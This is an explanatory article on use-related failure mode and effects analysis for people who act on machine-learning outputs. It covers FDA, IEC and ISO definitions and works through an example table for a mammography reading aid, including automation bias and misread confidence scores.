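# Use-related FMEA of human interaction with machine-learning outputs

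## What a use-related FMEA is and who acts on model outputs

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product could fail while it is still being designed. Engineers make a table listing the ways each part could fail, the consequences of each failure, and any safeguards against harm. A use-related FMEA uses the same kind of table but lists the user's tasks instead of parts and, for each task, what the user could do wrong or leave undone. The method developed around medical devices such as infusion pumps and blood glucose meters. Analysts now also apply it to people who act on the outputs of machine-learning models, which are programs that have learned from examples to classify, predict or steer.

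### One failure at a time

FMEA began in the US military. *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2024) traces the first description to MIL-P-1629, a 1949 procedure. Until then, engineers had dealt with failures mainly by testing a finished design. The new procedure required them to predict the failures, rate them and deal with the worst before releasing the design.

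The later military standard, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), set much of the vocabulary. A failure mode is "the manner by which a failure is observed", such as a valve staying shut or a signal never arriving. The cause, such as corrosion or a design defect, is separate, and so is the effect, which the analyst traces from the part to the assembly around it and then to the whole system. Engineers call this approach "bottom-up". The standard also allowed analysts to start from the system's functions and work downward when a design was too complex or too unfinished for a hardware list.

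To keep the work manageable, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. A product with 1,000 possible failures then needs 1,000 rows, whereas covering every pair of failures would take 499,500. The Department of Defense made an exception for failures that nobody would notice. For these, the analyst has to add a second failure and consider their combined effect.

Perreault and colleagues describe the columns of a typical table one by one, using a faulty circuit board to illustrate them. The example below is theirs, except for the control in the last row.

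| Column | What the analyst enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Element | A part of the system | Circuit board |
| Function | What the part should do | Send a signal that starts a monitoring program |
| Failure mode | How the part falls short of its function | No signal |
| Local effect | What happens at the part | The monitoring program does not start |
| Final effect | What happens to the system or its user | The user gets no warning of the system's error state |
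| Cause | What produced the failure mode | Damage to a component on the board |
| Existing controls | What already prevents or limits the failure | A self-test at start-up |

Other columns list the planned design changes and scores for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Analysts commonly multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

The chain in this example ends with a person who sees no warning, and the table has no row for what that person does next. The 1980 standard treats the operator mostly as a remedy. The Department of Defense asked analysts to record how an operator would discover each failure, and it listed the operator's actions among the "compensating provisions" that could cancel or soften the failure's effect. It also left software out altogether. Such a table had no obvious place for an operator who makes things worse or for a program that runs as written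 but gives a bad answer.

### From parts to people

A Canadian patient died after a nurse programmed an infusion pump to deliver a drug over 4 hours instead of 4 days, 24 times the intended rate. Pelayo, Marcilly and Bellandi (2021), in *Human factors engineering for medical devices*, use the case to show what an analysis of parts leaves out. Because a pump can carry out such an instruction without malfunctioning, a complete and correct FMEA of its motor, battery and circuit boards could still contain nothing about this error.

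For a long time, the usual response to such cases was to blame the user for being careless, badly trained or unfamiliar with the manual. As Pelayo and colleagues recount, specialists came to see the error as a product of the whole system in which the person works, including the design of the device. European regulators then replaced the term "user error" with "use error". A use error is, roughly, something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect, whether or not the user was at fault. The new term changes what an investigator looks for. Blaming the nurse leads to retraining, whereas an investigator who examines the pump may find that it accepts hours and days with equal ease and shows the difference in small print, and may recommend a different screen.

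By July 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had brought device use into risk management with *Medical Device Use-Safety*, a guidance document by two of its staff, Kaye and Crowley. Its successor, the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), explains how FMEA works when applied to people's use of a device. The team might include a patient or clinician who uses the device, a design engineer and a specialist in human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment). They start from the user's interactions with the device, imagine how each could go wrong and work upward to the harm. Fault tree analysis, a related method, instead starts from a hazard and works down to the events that could produce it.

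To have interactions to start from, the team needs a list of tasks. The FDA's example is a hand-held blood glucose meter, with seven:

1. Put the test strip into the meter.
2. Lance a finger.
3. Apply the blood to the strip.
4. Wait for the result.
5. Read the displayed value.
6. Interpret the value.
7. Decide what to do next.

For each task, the analyst considers what the user has to perceive, think and physically do. Someone may fail to notice the number, misunderstand it, or understand it and press the wrong button. The first three tasks are mostly manual, and an observer could see many of the mistakes, but the last three happen largely in the user's head. For someone who acts on a model's output, reading, interpreting and deciding make up nearly the whole job.

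The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, compared the two versions and found new definitions but a largely unchanged process. Names for the table vary. The FDA calls it a use-related risk analysis (URRA), which links each task to its possible use errors, their harms and the controls against them. Emergo by UL, another consultancy, treats the use FMEA, or uFMEA, as one form of URRA.

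These tables all use three terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. Suppose a diabetic patient misreads the meter and injects too much insulin. The misreading is the use error, the excess insulin is the hazard, its presence in the patient's body is the hazardous situation, and the loss of consciousness that follows is the harm.

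Teams argue about which link in the chain of events is the hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, gives the example of a program that displays the wrong medication because of a bug. The bug, the display and the medication are all potential sources of harm, so all three fit the definition. One solution is to use "hazard" only for the last link before the hazardous situation. The wrong medication is then the hazard, and the bug is one of its causes. Under that convention, a model's wrong output is usually also a cause, because a person's decision comes between it and the hazard.

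Two international standards govern this work for medical devices. *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) describes how a manufacturer should identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and monitor the controls for as long as the device exists. It leaves the manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The companion standard on usability engineering is IEC 62366-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2020), which sets out how a manufacturer should analyse, design and evaluate a user interface so that people can use the device safely. It covers correct use and use errors. A manufacturer may identify deliberate abuse during this process, but the process is not meant to assess or reduce it.

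### What a model gives its user

A machine-learning model's output may be a label ("pneumonia"), a mark on an image, a score between 0 and 1, an alert or a paragraph of generated text. It may also be a control action, such as turning a steering wheel, in which case the user has no message to read and has to judge the system by what it does.

Such an output goes wrong in a different way from an instrument reading. A pressure gauge measures one quantity, and its maker can state a tolerance that should hold for every reading. If the error exceeds that tolerance, something has worn, drifted or broken, and a technician can find it. A model infers its answer from patterns it learned in past cases, so it can be wrong without any such fault when a new case is an exception to those patterns.

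As an invented but unremarkable example, suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have a tumour. A reading aid marks 9 of the 10 tumours and also marks something harmless on 50 of the 990 healthy scans. The radiologist using it sees 59 marked scans, of which 9 (about 15%) show a tumour, and the tenth tumour has no mark. The software ran as designed on every scan, so a repair technician would find nothing to repair. The manufacturer can lower the threshold for a mark to catch the tenth tumour, but this would also produce more false marks.

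The maker of a reading aid can state how often it is right on average, but that figure gives the radiologist limited help in judging its output on a particular scan. The errors also don't always occur where a person would expect them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that leading general-purpose systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. A reading aid is a much narrower product, but its errors can also be somewhat hard to predict. Good work on hard cases is a fair reason to trust a human colleague on easy ones, but a weaker reason to trust a model.

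A model can also change while its user interface stays the same. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in the FDA presentation *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, use the example of software that detects lesions in the gastrointestinal tract. The manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, the users or their training. Under the FDA's scheme, it has to submit only a brief summary of its human-factors evaluation, with a statement that the change does not affect use. That is reasonable if the interface is all that shapes users' behaviour, but less clearly so if doctors have learned from experience when to trust the old algorithm.

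The rule of considering one failure at a time fits reading aids imperfectly, because harm usually occurs only when the model gives a wrong output and a person accepts it. Each event can look harmless when analyzed alone. An analyst who assumes the radiologist is alert will write that the radiologist catches the error, and one who assumes the output is correct will write that accepting it does no harm. The 1980 exception for failures that nobody notices fits better, because a wrong output often looks exactly like a right one.

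### A radiologist, a driver and a plant operator

The people who act on model outputs differ in how much time they have and what else they can look at, as three imagined cases show.

A radiologist reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. On one image, the software leaves a faint shadow near the edge unmarked, and she moves on to the next patient. The shadow was visible and she was free to disagree with the software, but she might have looked longer without it.

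A driver is supervising a lane-keeping system, which steers the car by following the road markings through a camera. The markings disappear at some roadworks, so the system stops steering and a small green symbol on the dashboard turns grey. The driver is watching the traffic and believes the car is still steering itself, and he has perhaps a few seconds to notice that it isn't.

An operator in a chemical plant receives an alert from a model trained on the normal pattern of several hundred compressor sensors. The screen shows "anomaly, 0.87". She takes this to mean an 87% chance of a fault and shuts the compressor down, at considerable cost. But the number measures how far the readings are from the normal pattern, on a scale the developer chose for convenience. She had several minutes and could have sent someone to look at the machine.

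ISO 14971 and IEC 62366-1 apply only to the radiologist's aid, since the other two products are not medical devices. Makers of those products can still use the method. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition of ISO 14971, states in its introduction that makers of other products could use the document as guidance.

The radiologist's lapse shows automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output over other evidence, which can lead a user to follow wrong advice or miss what the aid did not flag. The operator mistook a confidence score, a number attached to an output, for the probability that the output was right. The driver experienced mode confusion, which means believing an automated system is in a different state from its actual one. Each of these errors can occur in other professions. The radiologist's aid may also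 show confidence scores, and an operator can lose track of whether a controller is in automatic or manual mode.

A row in a use-related FMEA needs a task, a wrong action or omission that the team can name in advance, and the harm that results. The nurse's mistake with the infusion pump fits easily. The driver's failure is harder to write down, because at the moment it happens he is doing what he did safely a minute earlier. With the radiologist, it is not clear that any single reading contains an error an observer could point to, because she might have missed the shadow without the aid too. The question is which of these failures a list of use errors can capture and which need another method.

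## How the table of use errors is built

A team building a use-related FMEA starts by describing the people who will use the product and finishes by naming a test for each safeguard. This section uses an imaginary reading aid for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) as its example because it has most of the features that cause problems. The aid outlines areas that may be cancer. For each area, it suggests a category, such as "benign", "probably benign" or "suspicious", and shows a confidence score between 0 and 1. It also has an adjustable operating point, the score an area must reach to be outlined.

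### Users, setting and tasks

Before looking for errors, the team writes down who the users are, where they work and what the user interface includes. The FDA's 2016 guidance suggests recording details such as users' eyesight, memory, training and experience with similar devices, and the light, noise and clutter around them.

The mammography aid has two groups of users. Radiologists read the images in a dark room, working through a long list of patients and occasionally interrupted by phone calls. A lead radiologist sets the operating point when the hospital installs the software and may not adjust that setting again for a year. Some of the radiologists have probably used another company's aid, which the team should note because people expect a new device to work like the ones they know. A score of 0.9 may have meant something different on the old aid.

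Next, the team breaks the use of the aid into tasks. A radiologist's work on one patient might look like this:

1. Open the patient's exam, which has four images.
2. Check that the aid has analysed all four.
3. Read the images with the outlines hidden.
4. Show the outlines and look at each outlined area.
5. Interpret the confidence score for each area.
6. Accept the suggested category or choose another.
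7. Decide whether to call the patient back for more tests, and sign the report.

Setting the operating point is a separate task for the lead radiologist.

The team has to judge how finely to divide the work. In *Techniques for Usability Risk Assessment during Medical Device Design*, Ravizza, Diaz Lantada and colleagues (2019) recommend quick expert reviews early on. Once the design is more settled, they recommend describing use in very fine detail and asking "what happens if…" at every step. A single task called "read the mammogram with the aid" would yield little more than the error "reads it wrongly". But mental work is harder to divide than manual work. Putting a test strip into a glucose meter has a clear beginning and end, whereas a radiologist may take in the outline, the score and the category in one glance.

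A team can also easily leave out a task that matters. A radiologist who expects the software to catch whatever she misses might hurry through reading the images with the outlines hidden. Research Collective reports that the FDA, in its August 2026 revision, defines a task as one or more interactions with the device to achieve a desired result. This step barely involves the aid, so a team could reasonably skip it.

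### Perception, cognition and action

Errors of perception, cognition and action can all occur in a single task, such as accepting or changing the software's category. The radiologist could misread "probably benign" as "benign", which is an error of perception. She could read the category correctly but agree with it when it is wrong, which is an error of cognition. Or she could decide on "suspicious" but click the line above it, which is an error of action. These errors need different remedies. Larger type might prevent the misreading and more space between the menu lines might prevent the wrong click, but neither would help her disagree with the software when it is wrong.

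The FDA's model of device use also includes the device's feedback, which starts the next round of perceiving, thinking and acting. A nurse who types a new rate into an infusion pump sees the new rate on the screen. A radiologist who dismisses an outline the software has drawn over a real tumour gets no such feedback. She may learn of her mistake at the patient's next screening, a year or more later, or never. The analyst therefore can't assume that users will notice and correct their errors.

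### The nine columns

In July 2026, Fiala and Maiorana presented a version of the FDA's URRA table with nine columns. The example entries below are for an auto-injector, a pen that patients use to inject themselves. They come from the FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses for Drugs, Biological Products* (2024), a draft guidance that covers products combining a drug with a device.

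| Column | What the analyst enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task ID | A label for the task | 4 |
| User task | A specific task involving the device | Press the green button to the injection site and hold for 10 seconds |
| Possible use error | What the user could do wrong or leave undone | Holds the button for less than 10 seconds |
| Hazardous situation | The circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard | The patient gets less than the full dose |
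| Potential harm | The specific harm to the patient or user | Poorer control of symptoms, even after one error |
| Severity of harm | A level on the manufacturer's own scale | None given |
| Critical task | Yes or no | Yes |
| Risk control measures | Design features, on-screen text, labels or instructions | An instruction to hold the button until it clicks |
| Validation method | The test that will check the control | A simulated injection in a study with users |

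For a medical device, a task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, would or could cause serious harm. For drug-device products like this one, any harm is enough. The same draft has a row for a patient who fails to pull off the pen's cap. The medicine is not urgent, so the delay does little harm and the task is not critical. Oddly, the cap row has a stronger control, a cap that comes off with a light pull, than the button row, which has only an instruction.

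An earlier version of the table, in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), had a single column for hazards and harm. Separate columns are useful for a reading aid because the same hazardous situation can lead to very different amounts of harm. A woman who goes home with an unreported tumour is in a hazardous situation, but the harm depends on how fast the tumour grows and when someone else finds it.

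The table has no column for likelihood, because the FDA considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine. Unlike an ordinary FMEA table, it also has no column for the cause of the error. The FDA's guidance covers causes during task analysis, when the analyst considers what circumstances might lead to each error, but a team can fill in all nine columns without recording why anyone would make the mistake. This omission matters little when someone releases a button too early, but it matters more when a radiologist agrees with a wrong answer.

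### Where the rows come from

Fiala and Maiorana name three sources for the table: risk-analysis methods such as FMEA, known problems with use, and formative evaluations, in which people try out unfinished designs. A team can find many errors by talking through the tasks. It can find others by applying guidewords, which are general types of error, to every step.

The standard example is SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, which Embrey presented at a nuclear-power meeting in 1986. In the procedure Stanton and Baber describe in *Error by design*, the analyst first draws up a hierarchy of goals and the steps that achieve them, then assigns each step at the bottom of the hierarchy to one of five classes of behaviour. Each class has its own list of errors. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, a study of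 a procedure for opening the windpipe, gives a version that lists 24 types of error. The mammography steps in this table are added as examples.

| Behaviour | Mammography step | Errors to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Click on a category | Too long or short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong action on wrong object |
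| Retrieval | Read the score | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
| Checking | Confirm that the aid has analysed all four images | Omitted; incomplete; wrong object; wrong check; mistimed; wrong check on wrong object |
| Selection | Choose a category | Omitted; wrong selection |
| Communication | Report the finding to the clinic | Not communicated; wrong information; incomplete |

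The analyst keeps only the errors that someone who knows the work finds credible. For each one, the analyst describes the consequences, whether a later step could correct it, how likely and how serious it is, and what might prevent it. A small team can do this. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, seven people received training and then analysed the dispensing of medicines in three meetings of 57 to 85 minutes each.

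Stanton and Baber tested whether the guidewords help. They asked three groups of 36 students to predict the errors people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine, then compared the predictions with 75 real purchases, in which observers had seen nine types of error. One group had only general training in human error, one used SHERPA, and one used TAFEI (Task Analysis for Error Identification). The SHERPA group predicted more of the errors that occurred, but also more errors that nobody made, than the TAFEI group did.

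A TAFEI analyst draws a diagram of the machine's states and looks for transitions that the machine permits but that don't lead toward the user's goal. In an earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground, expert analysts predicted 12 types of error with SHERPA, nine of which occurred, and 10 with TAFEI, all of which occurred.

Stanton and Baber worry that too many false predictions could ruin a method's credibility, which is a fair concern for a vending machine. For a medical device, an error that doesn't occur in 75 uses may still belong in the table if it could kill someone. A more important limitation here is that observers counted only the errors they could see, such as pressing the wrong button, so the experiments don't show how well either method predicts misunderstandings.

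SHERPA's retrieval errors cover getting no information or the wrong information, but SHERPA has no guideword for getting the right information and misunderstanding it. *A Use Error Taxonomy for Improving Human-Machine Interface Design in Medical Devices* (Silva, Masci and colleagues, 2018) includes this error.

Their taxonomy starts from a model of problem-solving with seven stages. The user forms a goal, chooses a strategy, works out the actions, carries them out, perceives the result, interprets it and judges whether the goal has been met. At each stage, Silva and colleagues considered three kinds of error:

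- **Slip:** the user does something other than what they intended.
- **Lapse:** the user misses an action because memory, attention or judgement fails for a moment.
- **Mistake:** the user follows a wrong plan.

Not every kind of error can occur at every stage, and the possible combinations gave 13 types. Silva and colleagues added three more for the mental shortcuts that practised users take to skip stages. A rule-based shortcut error, for example, occurs when a rule that normally works fails in a particular case.

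Each type comes with examples of design flaws that tend to cause it, which makes the list more useful to a designer than a bare guideword. One example under "interpretation mistake" is a pump that shows the infusion rate without its units. Silva and colleagues tried the taxonomy on 53 known use errors from 16 medical devices, and 52 of them each fitted exactly one type. This suggests that the types are broad enough and fairly distinct. But sorting past errors is easier than predicting new ones, which Silva and colleagues didn't test.

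The team also collects known problems with similar devices. The FDA suggests looking in complaint files, recalls and its database of incident reports, and talking to the staff who sell the device or train its users. These sources work best for errors that somebody notices. When a radiologist accepts a wrong category, the report looks ordinary, so nobody has a reason to complain.

Finally, the team watches people use a prototype. The FDA insists on this because use errors are often "surprising" to analysts. The team adds a row to the table for each new error and can revise the table throughout the design process.

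### Four rows for the mammography aid

The first seven columns for four of the aid's possible use errors might look like this.

| Task ID | User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Severity | Critical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | Check that the aid has analysed all four images | Believes an image was analysed when it was not | A patient with a tumour on that image gets a normal report | Late diagnosis, heavier treatment or death | Serious | Yes |
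| 4A | Look at each outlined area | Overlooks an outline | A patient with a tumour gets a normal report | Late diagnosis, heavier treatment or death | Serious | Yes |
| 5A | Interpret the confidence score | Takes 0.9 as a 90% chance of cancer | A healthy patient has a biopsy she doesn't need | Pain, bleeding, infection or anxiety | Moderate | Yes, because of low scores |
| 6A | Accept the suggested category or choose another | Accepts "benign" for a tumour | A patient with a tumour gets a normal report | Late diagnosis, heavier treatment or death | Serious | Yes |

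The manufacturer chooses the severity scale. In its 2022 draft, the FDA counted an injury as serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A cancer that goes untreated for a year or more could easily qualify. Three rows therefore end in the same harm with the same rating, and all four tasks are critical. For this product, the severity column does little to help the team decide which error to work on first.

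The harm from misreading the score is harder to trace. Suppose only 30% of the areas scoring around 0.9 turn out to be cancer. A radiologist who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of cancer would normally order a biopsy, but she would do the same at 30%, so her mistake would change nothing. It would do harm if the true figure were 1% and she would otherwise have waited. Misreading low scores could be more dangerous. If the hospital has chosen a low operating point, some outlined areas might score 0.01. Someone who takes this as a 1% chance could dismiss an area where the real chance is 10%. That error needs its own row in the table, and it makes the task critical.

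A misunderstanding can also cause the same error many times. In its draft for drug-device products, the FDA advises manufacturers to consider the effects of a user repeating an error, since one that does little harm once may do more over time. A radiologist may overlook an outline only once, but if she misunderstands the score, she will misunderstand it for every patient until someone corrects her.

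### Controls and their tests

The FDA follows ISO 14971 in ranking risk controls. A safer design ranks first, followed by protective measures such as alerts and interlocks that block an action until the user has met some condition. Information, such as warnings, manuals and training, ranks last because people forget their training and may not have the manual at hand.

One of the FDA's examples of safer design is automating a function that people often get wrong. The mammography aid is a control of this kind, since radiologists also overlook tumours when they work without it. All four use errors in the table arise from using the aid.

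The remaining two columns might look like this.

| Task ID | Risk control measures | Validation method |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | A "not analysed" banner across the image; the radiologist must acknowledge it before signing | Simulated reading session with one unanalysed image |
| 4A | High-contrast outlines; a count of the outlines she has not yet opened | Simulated reading session with some outlines near the edge of the image |
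| 5A | In place of the score, the percentage of similar areas that proved to be cancer; an explanation in the manual | Knowledge task on what the displayed figure means |
| 6A | The suggested category stays hidden until she has entered her own | Simulated reading session in which some suggestions are wrong |

In a simulated session, people use the device in a realistic setting while observers record what they do. The FDA defines a knowledge task as one that requires the user to understand information in the product's labelling and that is hard to evaluate by watching. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA gives the example of a device that nobody should use in an oxygen-rich environment. Staging that situation would probably reveal little, so the tester asks users about it.

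The FDA recommends open-ended, neutral questions. Asking "What does this number tell you about the patient?" can reveal a misunderstanding that the team had not thought of. If the team instead asks "Does 0.9 mean a 90% chance of cancer?", the radiologist may suspect from the wording that the answer is no.

### What the analyst has to know already

Almost any team would think of a radiologist overlooking an outline. SHERPA has a guideword for this error, an incomplete check, and the designer can respond with brighter outlines and a counter. It is harder to work out why radiologists overlook outlines. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the software marked 59, and 9 of those, about one in seven, showed a tumour. If the lead radiologist lowers the operating point to catch the tenth tumour and the software then marks 210 scans, only one in 21 of them shows a tumour.

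A radiologist who has found nothing behind the last 20 outlines may barely glance at the next one. She will still open it, so the counter of unopened outlines will drop to zero. An analyst who knows that attention fades when most alerts are false will look for a remedy in the choice of operating point, but that choice is a different user's task and is listed elsewhere in the table.

Identifying the unanalysed image as a source of error takes more knowledge of software than of psychology. An image may fail to reach the aid, or the aid may reject it. Either way, the image has no outlines and looks just like one on which the software found nothing. A TAFEI diagram would show this mechanically, with one state for "analysed, nothing found" and another for "not analysed", and the radiologist could sign the report from either. The designer has to make the two states look different. The analyst still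 has to realise that people tend to take an image without outlines as good news, because otherwise the team may decide that a line in the manual is enough.

Silva and colleagues' "interpretation mistake" is a clear prompt for the misread score, but the analyst still has to work out which wrong meaning people will choose. To write the row, someone on the team has to know that people readily take a number between 0 and 1 for a probability, and someone has to know how often areas with a score of 0.9 prove to be cancer among this hospital's patients. The engineers may know what the score measures without suspecting that anyone would misread it. The radiologist may misread it herself and so see no error to report. Once the row is in the table, the designer has to measure how often areas scored 0.9 are cancer before deciding what to display.

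The row for accepting a wrong category is the easiest to write, because SHERPA's "wrong selection" leads straight to it. It is also the hardest to use, because accepting the suggestion is right in most cases and the click is the same when the suggestion is wrong. The user goes along with the software because it is usually right, which in Silva and colleagues' terms is probably a rule-based shortcut error. One design flaw they link to such errors is feedback that fails to warn the user when an action doesn't suit the situation. The designer of the aid can't just add that warning, because software that could detect the wrong category would have suggested a different one.

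Teams that fill in the first seven columns identically may still choose different controls, depending on what they believe caused the error. A team that blames carelessness will probably add a reminder that radiologists should use their own judgement. A team that knows about automation bias may instead hide the suggestion until the radiologist has entered her own category.

A radiologist can explain that the software makes mistakes and still follow it on the next patient, so a knowledge task would not show which team is right. A simulated session would at least show how often people accept wrong suggestions. If they do so often, the team has to choose another control, and a table with no recorded cause gives it little help in choosing one.

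## What the rules count as a use error

The mammography table in the previous section lists accepting the software's "benign" result for a tumour as a possible use error. The radiologist could fairly object that she did nothing wrong. She read the category correctly, clicked the line she meant to and followed the manual. To do better, she would have had to know the software was wrong. Whether her click belongs in the table depends on how standards bodies and regulators define a few terms.

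### Accepting a wrong answer in good faith

IEC divides all use of a medical device into normal and abnormal use. Normal use consists of correct use and use errors. Abnormal use is, roughly, deliberate use against the instructions.

Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, a critique of the usability standards, quote IEC's definition of a use error. The definition depends only on whether the result differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected, so an action can be a use error even if no step was wrong. The manufacturer intended the aid to help find tumours, and the radiologist expected to send home a healthy woman, so the radiologist's click is a use error by the letter of the definition.

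Suppose she accepts "benign" for two similar-looking areas on the same morning, after studying each for the same time, but one of them is cancer. Under these rules, her click is correct use for the harmless area and a use error for the cancer, although she did the same thing both times.

The FDA proposed a narrower definition in its 2022 draft. An action was a use error only if the manufacturer had expected a different one. The result also had to surprise the user, had to be at least potentially harmful and could not be "caused solely by device failure". Two of these conditions are hard to apply to a model:

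- **What the manufacturer expected:** If the manual tells the radiologist to judge every area for herself, the manufacturer can call her click an error. If it tells her to consider the suggestion and then decide, she did what the manufacturer expected.
- **Device failure:** The software ran as designed, so arguably nothing failed. Even if a wrong category counts as a failure, it is rarely the only cause, because a person agreed with it.

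In some cases, the person's agreement hardly matters. For example, a program might detect a heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG) using patterns that no cardiologist can see. If it misses the disease, the doctor can see nothing on the trace that shows the result is wrong.

| What the user does | IEC definition | FDA's 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Means to click "suspicious" but clicks "benign" | Use error | Use error |
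| Accepts "benign" for a tumour she could have seen | Use error | Use error if the manufacturer expected her to judge for herself |
| Accepts a normal ECG result when no doctor could see the disease | Use error by the letter | Probably not, if a wrong result counts as a device failure |
| Accepts every category without looking, to finish early | Use error, or abnormal use if the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented it | Much the same |

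Asking whether a competent user could have acted differently with the information and time available is more useful than applying either definition. The radiologist could have, so she and the model both contributed to the harm, and a better model or interface might have prevented it. The cardiologist could not have acted differently based on the trace, so a warning to "use clinical judgement" would mostly shift the blame onto the user.

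The radiologist's click counts as normal use, and so falls within IEC's usability process, whether the team labels it correct use or a use error. However, the FDA's table has a column for possible use errors but none for correct use that ends in harm. A team that labels the click correct use would probably leave it to the engineers who measure how often the model misses a tumour. They would record an error rate, but the analysis would no longer consider whether the radiologist might have caught the error.

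### Causes outside the interface

A team that lists the click as a use error can still misidentify its cause. Strigini and Gadala, software reliability researchers at City, University of London, reviewed four IEC documents on usability and alarms. They thought it plausible that the documents had made patients safer, but their main complaint was that IEC concentrates on the user interface as both the cause of use errors and the remedy. IEC defines usability as a "characteristic of the user interface". In their view, IEC had shifted blame from users to interface designers and drawn attention away from causes that are harder to fix.

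To illustrate this, Strigini and Gadala took three use errors from IEC's guidance, each listed with an interface flaw that could explain it. They added other possible causes and remedies.

| Use error | Flaw in the interface | Another possible cause | Remedy for that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a dangerous rise in heart rate because the alarm limit is too high and the user relies on the alarm | The screen does not always show the limits | The user chose a poor limit through inexperience, or to reduce distracting alarms | Reconsider the default limits and how far users can change them |
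| Ignores a label about disconnecting the patient before switching off | The device does not ask for confirmation | The user is tired, or is used to devices that work the other way round | Ask for confirmation, or make the order irrelevant |
| Lets the battery run out despite a warning symbol | The symbol is not noticeable enough | Experience has taught the user to ignore the warning | Time the warning better, train users, and group or rank alarms |

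The two explanations for the dead battery lead to conflicting remedies. Making the symbol brighter helps someone who didn't see it but may further annoy someone who has learned to ignore it.

People also change how they work once they have an aid. Someone with a very reliable alarm may stop looking for danger and then miss a case they would have caught without it. Strigini and Gadala point out that this can be a rational way to save time and may even coincide with better overall results. But the risk can shift to the kinds of patients for whom the alarm works badly.

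Strigini and Gadala warn that telling users how often the device is wrong can backfire as a remedy. IEC's alarm standard encourages manufacturers to report this rate, but users may respond with "probability matching", agreeing with the device about as often as it is right. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A user who always agrees is also right 80% of the time, but one who agrees with a random 80% of the answers is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Overruling the aid helps only if the user has some idea of when it is wrong. A good explanation of how the device works may not help either, since it can make wrong advice more convincing.

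Strigini and Gadala also found a gap in the IEC's vocabulary. The IEC defines an "alarm condition" as the state of an alarm system that has determined that a hazard may exist. If the system misses the hazard, there is no alarm condition, although a note to the definition mentions missed alarm conditions. Strigini and Gadala feared that designers would pay less attention to such misses, including cases where a device switches to a fallback mode without a clear alert. In mammography, the equivalent is a tumour that the software does not outline.

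User tests are unlikely to expose these problems if each person uses the device once, often for the first time. Over-reliance takes time to develop, so Strigini and Gadala recommend studying devices after release, partly through their logs. By this argument, a simulated reading session with a few wrong suggestions could easily make a reading aid look safer than it is, because the radiologists have not yet learned to trust it.

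They concede that better rules would be difficult to write. Researchers disagree about the solutions, long enough tests may be too expensive or impossible, and many of the standards already exceed 100 pages. They suggest separate sections on the hard problems and extra questions for designers, such as whether the device helps where users most need help. These proposals are modest for such a broad critique, and a manufacturer could not use them to determine how much reliance is too much. IEC amended its main usability standard in June 2020 to correct 22 issues, but made no fundamental changes to the process.

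### Deliberate acts and foreseeable misuse

A user who widens an alarm limit to reduce distraction does so on purpose, and a patient's heart rate may then reach a dangerous level without setting off the alarm. IEC suggests interviewing users after a test to identify abnormal use. If the user understood how to use the device properly and consciously decided not to, the act is abnormal use, and IEC's usability process does not cover reducing its risk.

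Strigini and Gadala object that the manufacturer may have provoked this decision by designing a monitor with too many false alarms. IEC's definition gives them some support, since an act is abnormal only if it is also "beyond any further reasonable means" of control through the user interface. According to Research Collective, the FDA adopted very similar wording in August 2026. A manufacturer that could still reasonably improve the interface therefore can't dismiss the act as abnormal.

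However, the restriction to the user interface leaves a loophole. The rate of false alarms depends largely on the detection algorithm, so a manufacturer could argue that it had done everything reasonable to the screen and the sounds, and that widening the limits was therefore abnormal use. For a machine-learning product, this argument would exclude some of the most effective remedies, such as a better model or a different operating point.

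The Johner Institute gives a similar case as a clear example of abnormal use, in which a hospital technician switches off a respirator's safety alarms to stop people from triggering them by accident. Competent analysts could easily disagree about whether the manufacturer should have prevented either act.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard, covers some of what IEC's usability process leaves out. It requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is deliberate or accidental use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The Johner Institute gives the example of a family that shares a lancet for blood tests, although the instructions say to use each lancet only once. This is outside IEC's process, but the manufacturer still has to include it in the risk analysis. By contrast, a surgeon's use of an ordinary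 disposable scalpel for experimental microsurgery on nerves is too unusual to foresee.

A busy radiologist who looks only at the outlines, without reading the images herself, is much closer to the family with the lancet. Hospitals often buy software to save time, so the manufacturer can easily predict that staff will use it that way. It should therefore analyse this shortcut even if its usability team considers it abnormal.

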